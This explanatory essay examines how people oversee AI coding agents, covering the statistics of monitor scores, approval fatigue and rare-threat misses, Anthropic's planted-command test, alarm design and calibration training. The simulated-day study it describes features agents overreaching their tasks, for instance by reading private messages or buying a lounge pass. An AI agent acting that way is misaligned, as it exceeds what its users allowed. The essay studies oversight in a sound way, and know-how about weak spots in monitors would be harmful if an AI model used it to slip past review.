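Suppose a company looks up 40 past commands with a score of 87 and finds that 3 were harmful. The best estimate from these cases is 3 / 40, or 7.5%. To find a range, statisticians often add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, but here that gives −0.7% to 15.7%, and a probability can't be negative. Wilson's method avoids this problem. If p is the observed share and n is the number of cases, the 95% interval is

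(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For 3 cases in 40, it runs from about 3% to 20%.

A display of "87%" is wrong by almost 80 points, and "about 90%" is no better. A range of "80 to 95%" would be just as wrong while appearing to allow for error. The 40 cases are too few to give an exact probability, but they are more than enough to rule out 87%, since even the top of their interval is far below 80%.

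"7.5%" is too exact for a figure based on 40 commands, since one more harmful command would have made it 10%. The company could instead show "3 of 40 past commands with this score were harmful", which gives the developer both the estimate and the amount of evidence.

Rounded numbers, like verbal labels, need finer steps near zero. Rounding to the nearest 10% turns 87% into 90%, which changes few decisions, but it also turns 4% into 0%. If harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, a developer should block any action whose probability of harm is above 1%. A developer who believes the 0% will approve the action instead, which adds an expected loss 3 times that of a needless block.

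### One decision from a range

An overseer who wants to minimize expected loss compares a single probability with the cutoff, and the range around that probability doesn't change the decision. Suppose the true chance of harm is equally likely to be 3% or 12%, and count a needless block as a loss of 1 and harm as a loss of 9. The expected loss from approving is 0.27 at 3% and 1.08 at 12%, which averages 0.675, the same as at the average probability of 7.5%. The expected loss from blocking is 0.925 whether it is calculated from the two probabilities or from their average, so the overseer should approve.

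A range can even lead to a worse choice. A developer who sees only the range of 3% to 20% and takes its midpoint, 11.5%, would block because that is above the 10% cutoff. The best estimate, 7.5%, is below the cutoff. With so few cases, the best estimate also depends on what the company believed beforehand. It would be 4 / 42, or 9.5%, if the company had considered every possible share equally likely, and lower if it knew that harm was rare.

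The range does matter to an overseer who wants to limit the worst case, as in the earlier example of scores that may be up to 15 points off. With a range of 3% to 20%, that overseer should block the action, even though approving it has the lower expected cost. A company that shows ranges should therefore tell its overseers whether to limit the worst case or minimize the expected cost, because two overseers with the same information could otherwise make opposite decisions.

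### What the width is good for

The best argument for showing a range is that people can use its width to decide when to look for more information. Better evidence is more likely to change the decision if the range includes the cutoff than if the whole range is on one side of it.

The argument holds for evidence about the probability of harm, but not for checks on the command itself. The table compares the 40 past cases with a much larger set in which the same share was harmful. Harm is again 9 times as bad as a needless block, so the cutoff for blocking is a 10% probability of harm.

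| | 3 of 40 harmful | 3,000 of 40,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 95% interval | 3% to 20% | 7.2% to 7.8% |
| Choice with the lower expected cost | Approve | Approve |
| Most that a conclusive check is worth, in needless blocks | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Could a better estimate change the choice? | Yes | Almost certainly not |

The developer can find out whether this command is harmful by messaging the colleague who owns the branch. That check is equally useful in both columns, because its value depends on the best estimate, not on the width of the range. A narrow range is not a reason to skip the check, since about one in 13 such commands is harmful however precisely the company knows the rate.

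More past cases help only in the first column. If the true rate is equally likely to be 3% or 12%, finding out which would reduce the average loss per command from the equivalent of 0.675 needless blocks to 0.575, a reduction of 100 over 1,000 commands with this score. The width is therefore most useful to the team that runs the monitor, which can use it to choose which scores to investigate further. The team might find, for example, that commands affecting a shared server are harmful much more often than others with the same score.

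Developers might not notice how wide a range is. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies, people chose the advice 40.6% of the time with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a wider 95% interval, compared with 34.8% when they saw no range. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that halving or doubling a range's width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that people may not have known whether a range was wide without something to compare it with.

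Software can check for them whether the interval includes the cutoff and, if so, display a message such as "too few past cases to be sure" beside the best estimate. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from having few cases. If the company changed the agent last week, the real chance of harm could be well outside 3% to 20%, and the calculation would not show it.

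## Rare threats and repeated warnings

The first time a developer sees a score of 87, they may list the matching branches and message a colleague before deciding. By the five-hundredth score of the week, they have seen the outcomes of many earlier warnings and have other work waiting. Most experiments on displayed confidence ask people for a few dozen decisions and include many cases in which the AI is wrong, whereas an overseer may work for weeks without seeing a harmful command.

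### Fatigue, distrust and rarity

Fatigue builds up over many decisions and fades with rest. It can affect every approval, whether or not a monitor flagged the command. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. They describe users who get used to the prompts and start approving without looking, so the term covers habit as well as tiredness. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it on purpose.

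In the earlier example, 999 of the 1,079 high scores were false alarms. A developer who keeps checking such commands and finding nothing wrong learns to distrust that particular monitor and ignore its high scores, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This is partly an improvement, because a developer who once read a score of 87 as an 87% chance of harm now has a more realistic idea of what it means. A high score in this example means a 7.4% chance of harm, and whether the developer should act on that depends on the stakes.

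People can miss threats because they are rare, even when they are rested and have no monitor to distrust. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of airport baggage screening, explains that when targets are rare, people become less willing to say that one is present, look at fewer objects, and decide sooner that there is nothing to find. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A developer who expects nothing dangerous could likewise stop reading a command too soon, although reading a command is not the same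 as searching an X-ray.

A company could tell these causes apart by looking at when people miss harmful commands. If they miss fewer after a break, that suggests fatigue. If they ignore the monitor's flags but still catch harmful commands it didn't flag, they probably distrust the monitor. If people with little experience of the monitor miss harmful commands in the first few minutes of a session, that suggests the cause is the rarity of such commands or a poor display.

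### Anthropic's test of manual approval

In August 2026, when it made auto mode the default, Anthropic published the largest test of people approving agents' commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

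| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic published these totals and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement between tester and classifier, from which we can calculate how often both blocked or both approved a command. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the testers would have added little as a second check.

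Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit would produce such a fall, but the fall explains only a small part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. The announcement doesn't say how the vendor chose when to insert the command. Part of the fall could also come from differences between testers, if people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

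The rarity of the threat may explain more. Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. In the approval-screen study, where half of all requests were unsafe, volunteers with the conventional screen refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much rarity matters.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers usually do. They were not working on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated in a test environment, where a destructive command might not seem to matter. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably block more than 13.6%.

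Anthropic gives no rate of needless blocks for the testers or for auto mode in this study. Each tester faced one planted command, which was always dangerous, so someone who refused every prompt would have had a perfect result. Anthropic was also announcing its own product, and it chose what to test and publish. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to be meaningful despite these choices, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

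The testers saw no monitor score. The result is evidence that people miss a great deal when they approve commands without one, so a score could help a lot. It can't show whether seeing a score of 87 would have made testers stop and read the command, or whether after 50 prompts they would have stopped noticing the score too.

### Approval in everyday use

Similarly, Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The 97% is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were harmful. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. Still, the contrast shows that the same users will object when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

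*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides better evidence of a change over time. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, although the typical code change stayed the same size. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Some of the rise could still be justified if reviewers had learned which of an agent's changes to trust.

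Many users respond to repeated prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files contributed to 31. Some reports were in both groups.

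Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what people want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that learned its permissions from a tired developer's approvals would then allow the same actions automatically.

### Overreach that people approve

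People also approve actions they never asked for when they aren't tired and the threat isn't rare. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. The study took about 11 minutes.

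The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones they saw, or 40.3%. They approved calling the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time, but posting publicly that the user was travelling only 20.6% of the time. Without the airport call, the overall rate would have been 32.4%. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because overreach in the study meant any action that the assigned task didn't call for, even if the participant welcomed it as helpful.

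Another group saw only the 10 actions that a model had not allowed automatically, seven of which were overreaching. The group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Seeing fewer prompts, with a much higher share of overreaching actions, did not make people stricter, at least in so short a session.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the software asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. The researcher initially assigned participants at random, but later recruited extra people only for this group. The gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among those recruited before the change.

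The study can't show why the rule-writers were so lenient. They may have felt the rules had already dealt with the risk. If so, a monitor could have a similar effect, because a developer who knows software has screened a command may assume the command is safe enough to approve. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who blocked the least.

### Matching responses to reliability

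Research on alarms in aircraft and control rooms offers a longer record of how people treat warnings that are often false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true, for example. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none. In a dissertation on the same experiment, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly.

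Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

The loss is much greater when harm is rare but serious. If 7.4% of commands with high scores are harmful and a developer blocks 7.4% of those commands at random, the developer stops about 6 of the 80 harmful ones. When allowing a harmful command is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the total loss equals about 7,400 needless blocks. Blocking every command with a high score would reduce the loss to 999 needless blocks.

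People do much better when they can check the alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies while an alarm system inspected containers, and between 10% and 90% of its alarms were true, depending on the group.

In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ended up ignoring more than 90% of them. In the second experiment, students could check an alarm by looking at the container's data, which took about eight seconds away from ordering. In the groups with the least reliable systems, nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, students checked most of them, and about 98% of their decisions on alarms were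 correct. The results changed little when each check took 14 seconds.

Some distrust returned when students were given a third task. Those whose alarms were true only 10% of the time ignored most of them, while those whose alarms were true 30% of the time still usually checked. A developer supervising several agents may be in a similar position. The simulation was also easier than real oversight, because a check always gave the right answer and even the rarest faults occurred in about 5% of containers. Still, these experiments suggest that giving overseers quick access to evidence, and enough time to use it, protects against distrust better than asking them to take alarms seriously.

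### One alarm or several levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each indicating how probable a fault is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Operators performed a tracking task while a monitoring system indicated how likely a numerical display was to contain a signal. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load, but the experiment had only four participants.

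*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarm systems with one, two and three levels of warning in a study of 44 students, using the same kind of simulated plant. Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and every system gave 68 warnings. The students couldn't check the warnings, but they had practised with feedback and knew how often warnings at each level were correct.

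| Warning | Share that were true | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels: yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels: red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels: amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels: yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. This was because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly.

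On average, the students acted on only one of the 34 lowest-level warnings, although about six of those containers were faulty. This was sensible in the experiment because both kinds of mistake lost two points, so only warnings more than 50% likely to be true were worth acting on. An overseer with a 10% cutoff would make a serious error by ignoring such warnings, since they should block every command with an 18% chance of harm. The experiment doesn't show whether people would pay more attention to low-level warnings if misses were penalized more heavily.

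One strict alarm may work better than several levels. *Do we really need more stages?* added a single alarm that went off only for stronger signs of a fault, and 69% of its alarms were true. By itself, this system missed more faults than the others, but people using it missed the fewest because they acted on all of its alarms. Of the 14 people with three levels of warning, 10 ignored nearly all of the lowest-level warnings. The 59 people in the analysis could be the earlier 44 students plus one new group of 15, so the two papers may share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

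Evidence from aviation is less favourable to strict alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots fly a simulated course while an alert warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but systems that missed conflicts appeared to cause problems too. The researchers judged that a ratio of four false alerts to each miss was worthwhile. A system with three alert levels was no better than one with two.

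Levels may be most useful for deciding what to check. In an earlier experiment with 60 people, two of the Berlin researchers let half of the participants look at each container's data. Of these, people with a single alarm checked 92% of the alarms. People with two levels checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red ones, and acted directly on the rest. Both groups were equally accurate, but the two-level group got more of their other work done. This suggests giving a monitor one level that means "block" and another that means "look at the evidence". People would probably learn to ignore a low-level warning that gave them no evidence to look at.

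### Showing people fewer cases

If repeated prompts wear down scrutiny, a company can let software handle more commands and send people fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that sending the reviewer more cases can make the outcome less safe. The result comes from simulating this fatigue on scored actions, so it doesn't show how quickly real people tire.

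Selection also raises the share of harmful commands among those people see. In the earlier example, 0.1% of all actions were harmful, compared with 7.4% of those with high scores. But 20 of the 100 harmful actions had low scores, so people would never see them. Selection therefore stops more harm only if people catch more than 1.25 times as large a share of the harmful commands they see as they would when reviewing everything.

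That could easily happen if a shorter queue restored people's attention. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of harmful commands early in their sessions and 5% late in them. If people caught 5% when reviewing everything and 17% when reviewing only flagged commands, the number stopped out of 100 would rise from 5 to about 14. But nobody has shown that a shorter queue has this effect, and in the simulated day, people with fewer prompts were no stricter. Stopping 14 would also be a poor result, because automatic blocking at the same level would stop 80, though with 999 needless blocks.

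The main objection is that overseers lose practice when software makes most of the decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. But approving hundreds of harmless commands is poor practice for recognising a harmful one, because the developer sees almost no examples of harm and may mainly learn to approve quickly. A company that shortens the queue loses little if it provides better practice another way.

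Planted cases, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test, might help people catch rare threats, but research on rare targets gives them mixed support. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having a second person read each image. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that combining readers' judgements may not cancel their errors, because people who see the same low rate of positive cases can make the same mistakes.

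The effect of a planted case might also be brief. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Immediately after a visible failure, they found and resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent completed one task correctly between the failure and the defect, they resolved only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional planted case would not keep people alert for a week.

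Frequent drills may lead a developer who knows about them to mistake a real threat for a test. If a developer sees 1,000 commands a week and one is harmful, adding 50 planted ones raises the share of dangerous-looking commands to about 5%, but only one in 51 of those is real. The safest rule would be to block dangerous-looking commands even when they might be drills, since blocking a drill has no downside for the developer.

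## Whether training and experience make overseers better calibrated

Drills can teach overseers as well as keep them alert. A drill should teach whichever of two skills the overseer lacks. One is judging how certain to be about their own reading of a command. The other is knowing what a particular monitor's scores mean, for example that 30% of commands with a score of 87 are harmful.

Researchers use "calibration" for both the skill of estimating probabilities and the skill of interpreting a displayed score, but a developer can have one without the other. A developer who gives excellent probabilities after reading a command may still take a displayed 87 at face value, and one who has learned to discount the 87 may still be far too sure of their own reading. Calibration training is practice with feedback that aims to make people's probability judgements match observed frequencies. Most research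 on it concerns people's own estimates rather than how they interpret displayed scores.

### Practice with general-knowledge questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, put people through 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

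The two experiments trained only 24 people. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, also object that the research relied on acquaintances of the experimenters.

Some of the benefit may have lasted. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of the trained people between three months and a year later. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and with eight people who had studied probability judgement, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as which of two cities is larger, and gave the probability that each answer was right.

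| Group | Average confidence minus accuracy | Typical gap between confidence and accuracy | Answers given with 100% certainty | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +5.7 points | 11 points | 22.4% | 85% |
| Trained | −2.9 points | 7 points | 9.6% | 96% |
| Researchers | −6.8 points | 10 points | 7.7% | 97% |

The typical gap is the square root of the paper's calibration score, which is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and the share of right answers. The researchers knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected.

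The trained group's advantage may be partly luck. Participants got 81% of the easier questions right and 58% of the harder ones, so their confidence should also have differed by about 23 percentage points. From the harder questions to the easier ones, the trained people's confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained people and 60% for the researchers. Training had lowered people's confidence without making them better at recognising hard questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that the test happened to be about as difficult as the training, which suited people who had adjusted their confidence to that level.

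Recognising the hard cases helps an overseer more than being less confident about every case. A developer who is slightly less sure about every command will check more of them, but won't know which ones most need checking.

### A course for intelligence analysts

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial calibration course on 70 Canadian analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback.

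One of its techniques is the equivalent bet. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that deleting the branches is safe. The developer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the deletion is safe and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If the wheel seems the better bet, 80% is too high. Trainees also assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why it might be, and adjust their confidence.

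Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. They also gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities, aiming for a 90% chance that each range contained the true figure. Half of the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course.

Training had opposite effects on the two tasks. The analysts' ranges had been too narrow, and training improved them by 1.05 standard deviations. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident, and training made them more underconfident, by 0.37 standard deviations. Their accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have dropped by more than four points. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other (a correlation of −0.06).

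Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence in general and didn't teach them to judge it better. The study had no comparison group, so taking a second test may itself have changed some answers. It also compared only each analyst's average confidence with their overall accuracy, so someone who gave 80% for every answer and got 80% right would have scored perfectly.

Approving or blocking a command is more like answering a true-or-false question than estimating a range. A course that lowers confidence could make underconfident overseers defer too readily to a wrong score, but it could help overconfident ones even if their judgement doesn't improve. More doubt might have helped the testers in Anthropic's study of manual approval, who let 86% of the dangerous commands through, though they would probably also have blocked more harmless commands.

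### The forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that brief training can have lasting benefits comes from a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Volunteers in the team's Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not.

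The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and ignoring base rates. Everyone could see their own accuracy score, so the comparison measures what training added to that feedback.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis to four years in *Developing expert political judgment*. The table shows average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

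| Year | Without training | With probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Training improved calibration in both of the first two years, though the improvement was only just statistically significant. There was stronger evidence that training helped people distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't. This second result is encouraging for overseers, because general-knowledge practice and the analysts' course didn't improve that ability.

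The benefit lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months. People could reread the training material and the researchers revised it each year, so the results don't show that one 45-minute session worked for four years. Chang and colleagues also analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, who were presumably among the more committed.

Experience alone helped much less. In the second year, untrained people who had taken part before averaged 0.39, the same score as untrained newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but that may be because they followed the news more closely.

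In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who reported comparing the event with similar past events made more accurate forecasts. Forecasters chose when to use this method, so it may not have caused the greater accuracy. But an overseer who sees a score of 87 needs the same habit of asking how often similar commands have been harmful.

A smaller study by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had a similar result. In it, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took under half an hour and modestly improved calibration and accuracy.

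### What feedback has to contain

People in some occupations become well calibrated through their work. Kelly and Mandel mention weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, all of whom soon find out whether they were right. But learning the right answers isn't always enough. Pulford and Colman gave 150 students 20 trivia questions and told some of them the correct answer after each one. The feedback had no significant effect on overconfidence, although 20 questions may have been too few.

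A summary of one's own record may be more useful. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Participants received one of several kinds of feedback before each of the last three sessions. Showing people how well their earlier probabilities had matched the outcomes improved their calibration. According to Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a US Navy research programme, personal feedback of this kind works but warning people about overconfidence doesn't.

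Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's calibration reduced their overconfidence and information about the task improved their discrimination, but neither had the other's effect. A company would therefore need to give overseers both a record of their own judgements and lessons on what dangerous commands look like.

Overseers often get no feedback on their decisions. In a study by Paese and Sniezek, described by Pulford and Colman, people who practiced predicting the performance of baseball players became more confident but no more accurate. A developer who approves hundreds of commands and hears nothing more about them could likewise grow more confident without getting better at judging them.

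Missing outcomes also matter for a theoretical reason. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who know all earlier outcomes when they make each judgement should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be sound, in which case none of its commands are harmful, or faulty, in which case 20% are. Until a developer sees outcomes, they can't tell which kind of agent it is, so they should give each command a 10% chance of harm. Over many commands, however, the share that are harmful will be about 0% or 20%, not 10%.

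### Self-confidence when an AI helps

In *"Are You Really Sure?"* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues applied the idea of calibration training to decisions made with an AI's help, studying the effects of calibrating people's confidence in their own judgement. People who know when they are likely to be wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice.

Overseers also need to know how accurate the monitor's advice is. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a command is harmless, and judgements they make with that confidence are right 70% of the time. A monitor classifies the command as harmful with 87% confidence, but its verdicts at that level are right only 60% of the time. If allowing a harmful command is as bad as blocking a harmless one, and the developer must choose between the two judgements, they should follow their own. A developer who takes the 87% at face value will follow the monitor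 instead, even if they know how accurate their own judgement is.

The 2025 experiment with census records, described earlier, found that an AI's displayed confidence can shift people's confidence in themselves. This suggests that the effects of training before the task might not last once the AI appears. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, ran two studies on calibrating self-confidence before a task. They also examined ways to identify people who are already well calibrated, and whether it matters how much people enjoy thinking hard or how open they are to opposing evidence. Li and Steyvers studied how people learn what an AI's confidence means.

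### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for a session of about nine minutes. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned immediately whether their judgement was correct and earned one cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

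The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. The best rule was to believe the standard AI when its confidence was above 50%, the overconfident AI when it was above 75%, and the underconfident AI when it was above 25%. The reversed AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
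|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed AI was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups.

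Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two parts. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. This is the same curve as in Platt scaling, so people in effect recalibrate the score in their heads. After each trial, let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person's error is g − v, and the two numbers change as follows:

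new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates α and β set how much one result changes a person's view. They differ from person to person and depend on whether the AI was right. Both change after every trial, even when the AI was right, but they change more after a surprising result.

The average participant started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, and so read a stated 90% as about 89%. If the AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, the average learning rates in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w) lower b to 0.19 and w to 0.59, and the person reads the next 90% as about 82%. By the end of the experiment, b in that group had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so participants read a stated 60% as about 32%, down from about 71% at the start.

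To use the reversed AI's confidence correctly, people needed a negative w. It fell to −2.15 among people who learned and to about zero among those who didn't, so the second group had stopped using the confidence without discovering that it was reversed. A company could cause this problem by replacing a monitor whose high scores mean danger with one whose high scores mean safety.

### Twenty-five errors in nine minutes

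The experiment shows that people can learn the second skill quickly under ideal conditions, but few of those conditions hold for a developer who approves commands.

An AI that is right half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 trials. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a developer must see about 25,000 commands to encounter 25 harmful ones. At 200 commands a day, that takes 125 working days, or about six months.

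Developers also learn from harmless commands, because each one with a high score is a false alarm. The time they need therefore depends on what they have to learn. The monitor in the earlier example gave high scores to 80 of 100 harmful actions and to 999 of 99,900 harmless ones. The table assumes the same rates, 200 commands a day, and a developer who always discovers the outcome.

| To see 25 examples of | Commands needed | Working days |
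|---|---|---|
| A harmless command with a high score | 2,500 | 12.5 |
| A harmful command with a high score | 31,250 | 156 |
| A harmful command with a low score | 125,000 | 625 |

The developer could discover within three weeks that most alarms are false, but would need more than two years to see how often the monitor misses something. Since 7.4% of high scores are right, there is also about a 15% chance that the first 25 will all be false alarms, which may lead the developer to decide, wrongly, that the monitor is useless.

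The dots task was also easier because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that an ideal participant would have been right 97% of the time. Participants only had to find a dividing line, whereas a developer has to learn a frequency, such as 7.4%, and compare it with a cutoff.

Even these calculations assume that the developer learns the outcomes, since b and w can't change in the model without them. A developer who blocks every command with a score of 87 never learns that most were harmless, and so can go on trusting that score indefinitely. Harm from an approved command may also appear too late for the developer to learn much from it. A colleague might not notice a missing branch for weeks, and by then the developer may have forgotten the score.

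Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback, and that their participants had no chance to form their own judgement. A developer who can read the command might learn faster because they can see at once why an alarm was false. But practice can also make a display more harmful, as may have happened with the experienced raters in the Google DeepMind study.

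A central review team is in a better position than a single developer to become well calibrated. If it reviews only high-scoring commands from across the company, it will see 25 harmful ones in about 340 cases, which is less than two days' work at 200 cases a day. It will still have to investigate each case thoroughly enough to learn whether the command was harmful.

### Planted cases as lessons

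A company can plant harmful commands to give overseers feedback they would otherwise lack. The software from Anthropic's test of manual approval could plant these commands and immediately show the developer whether their decision was right. With one planted command a day, a developer would need 25 working days, rather than 125, to see 25 harmful examples.

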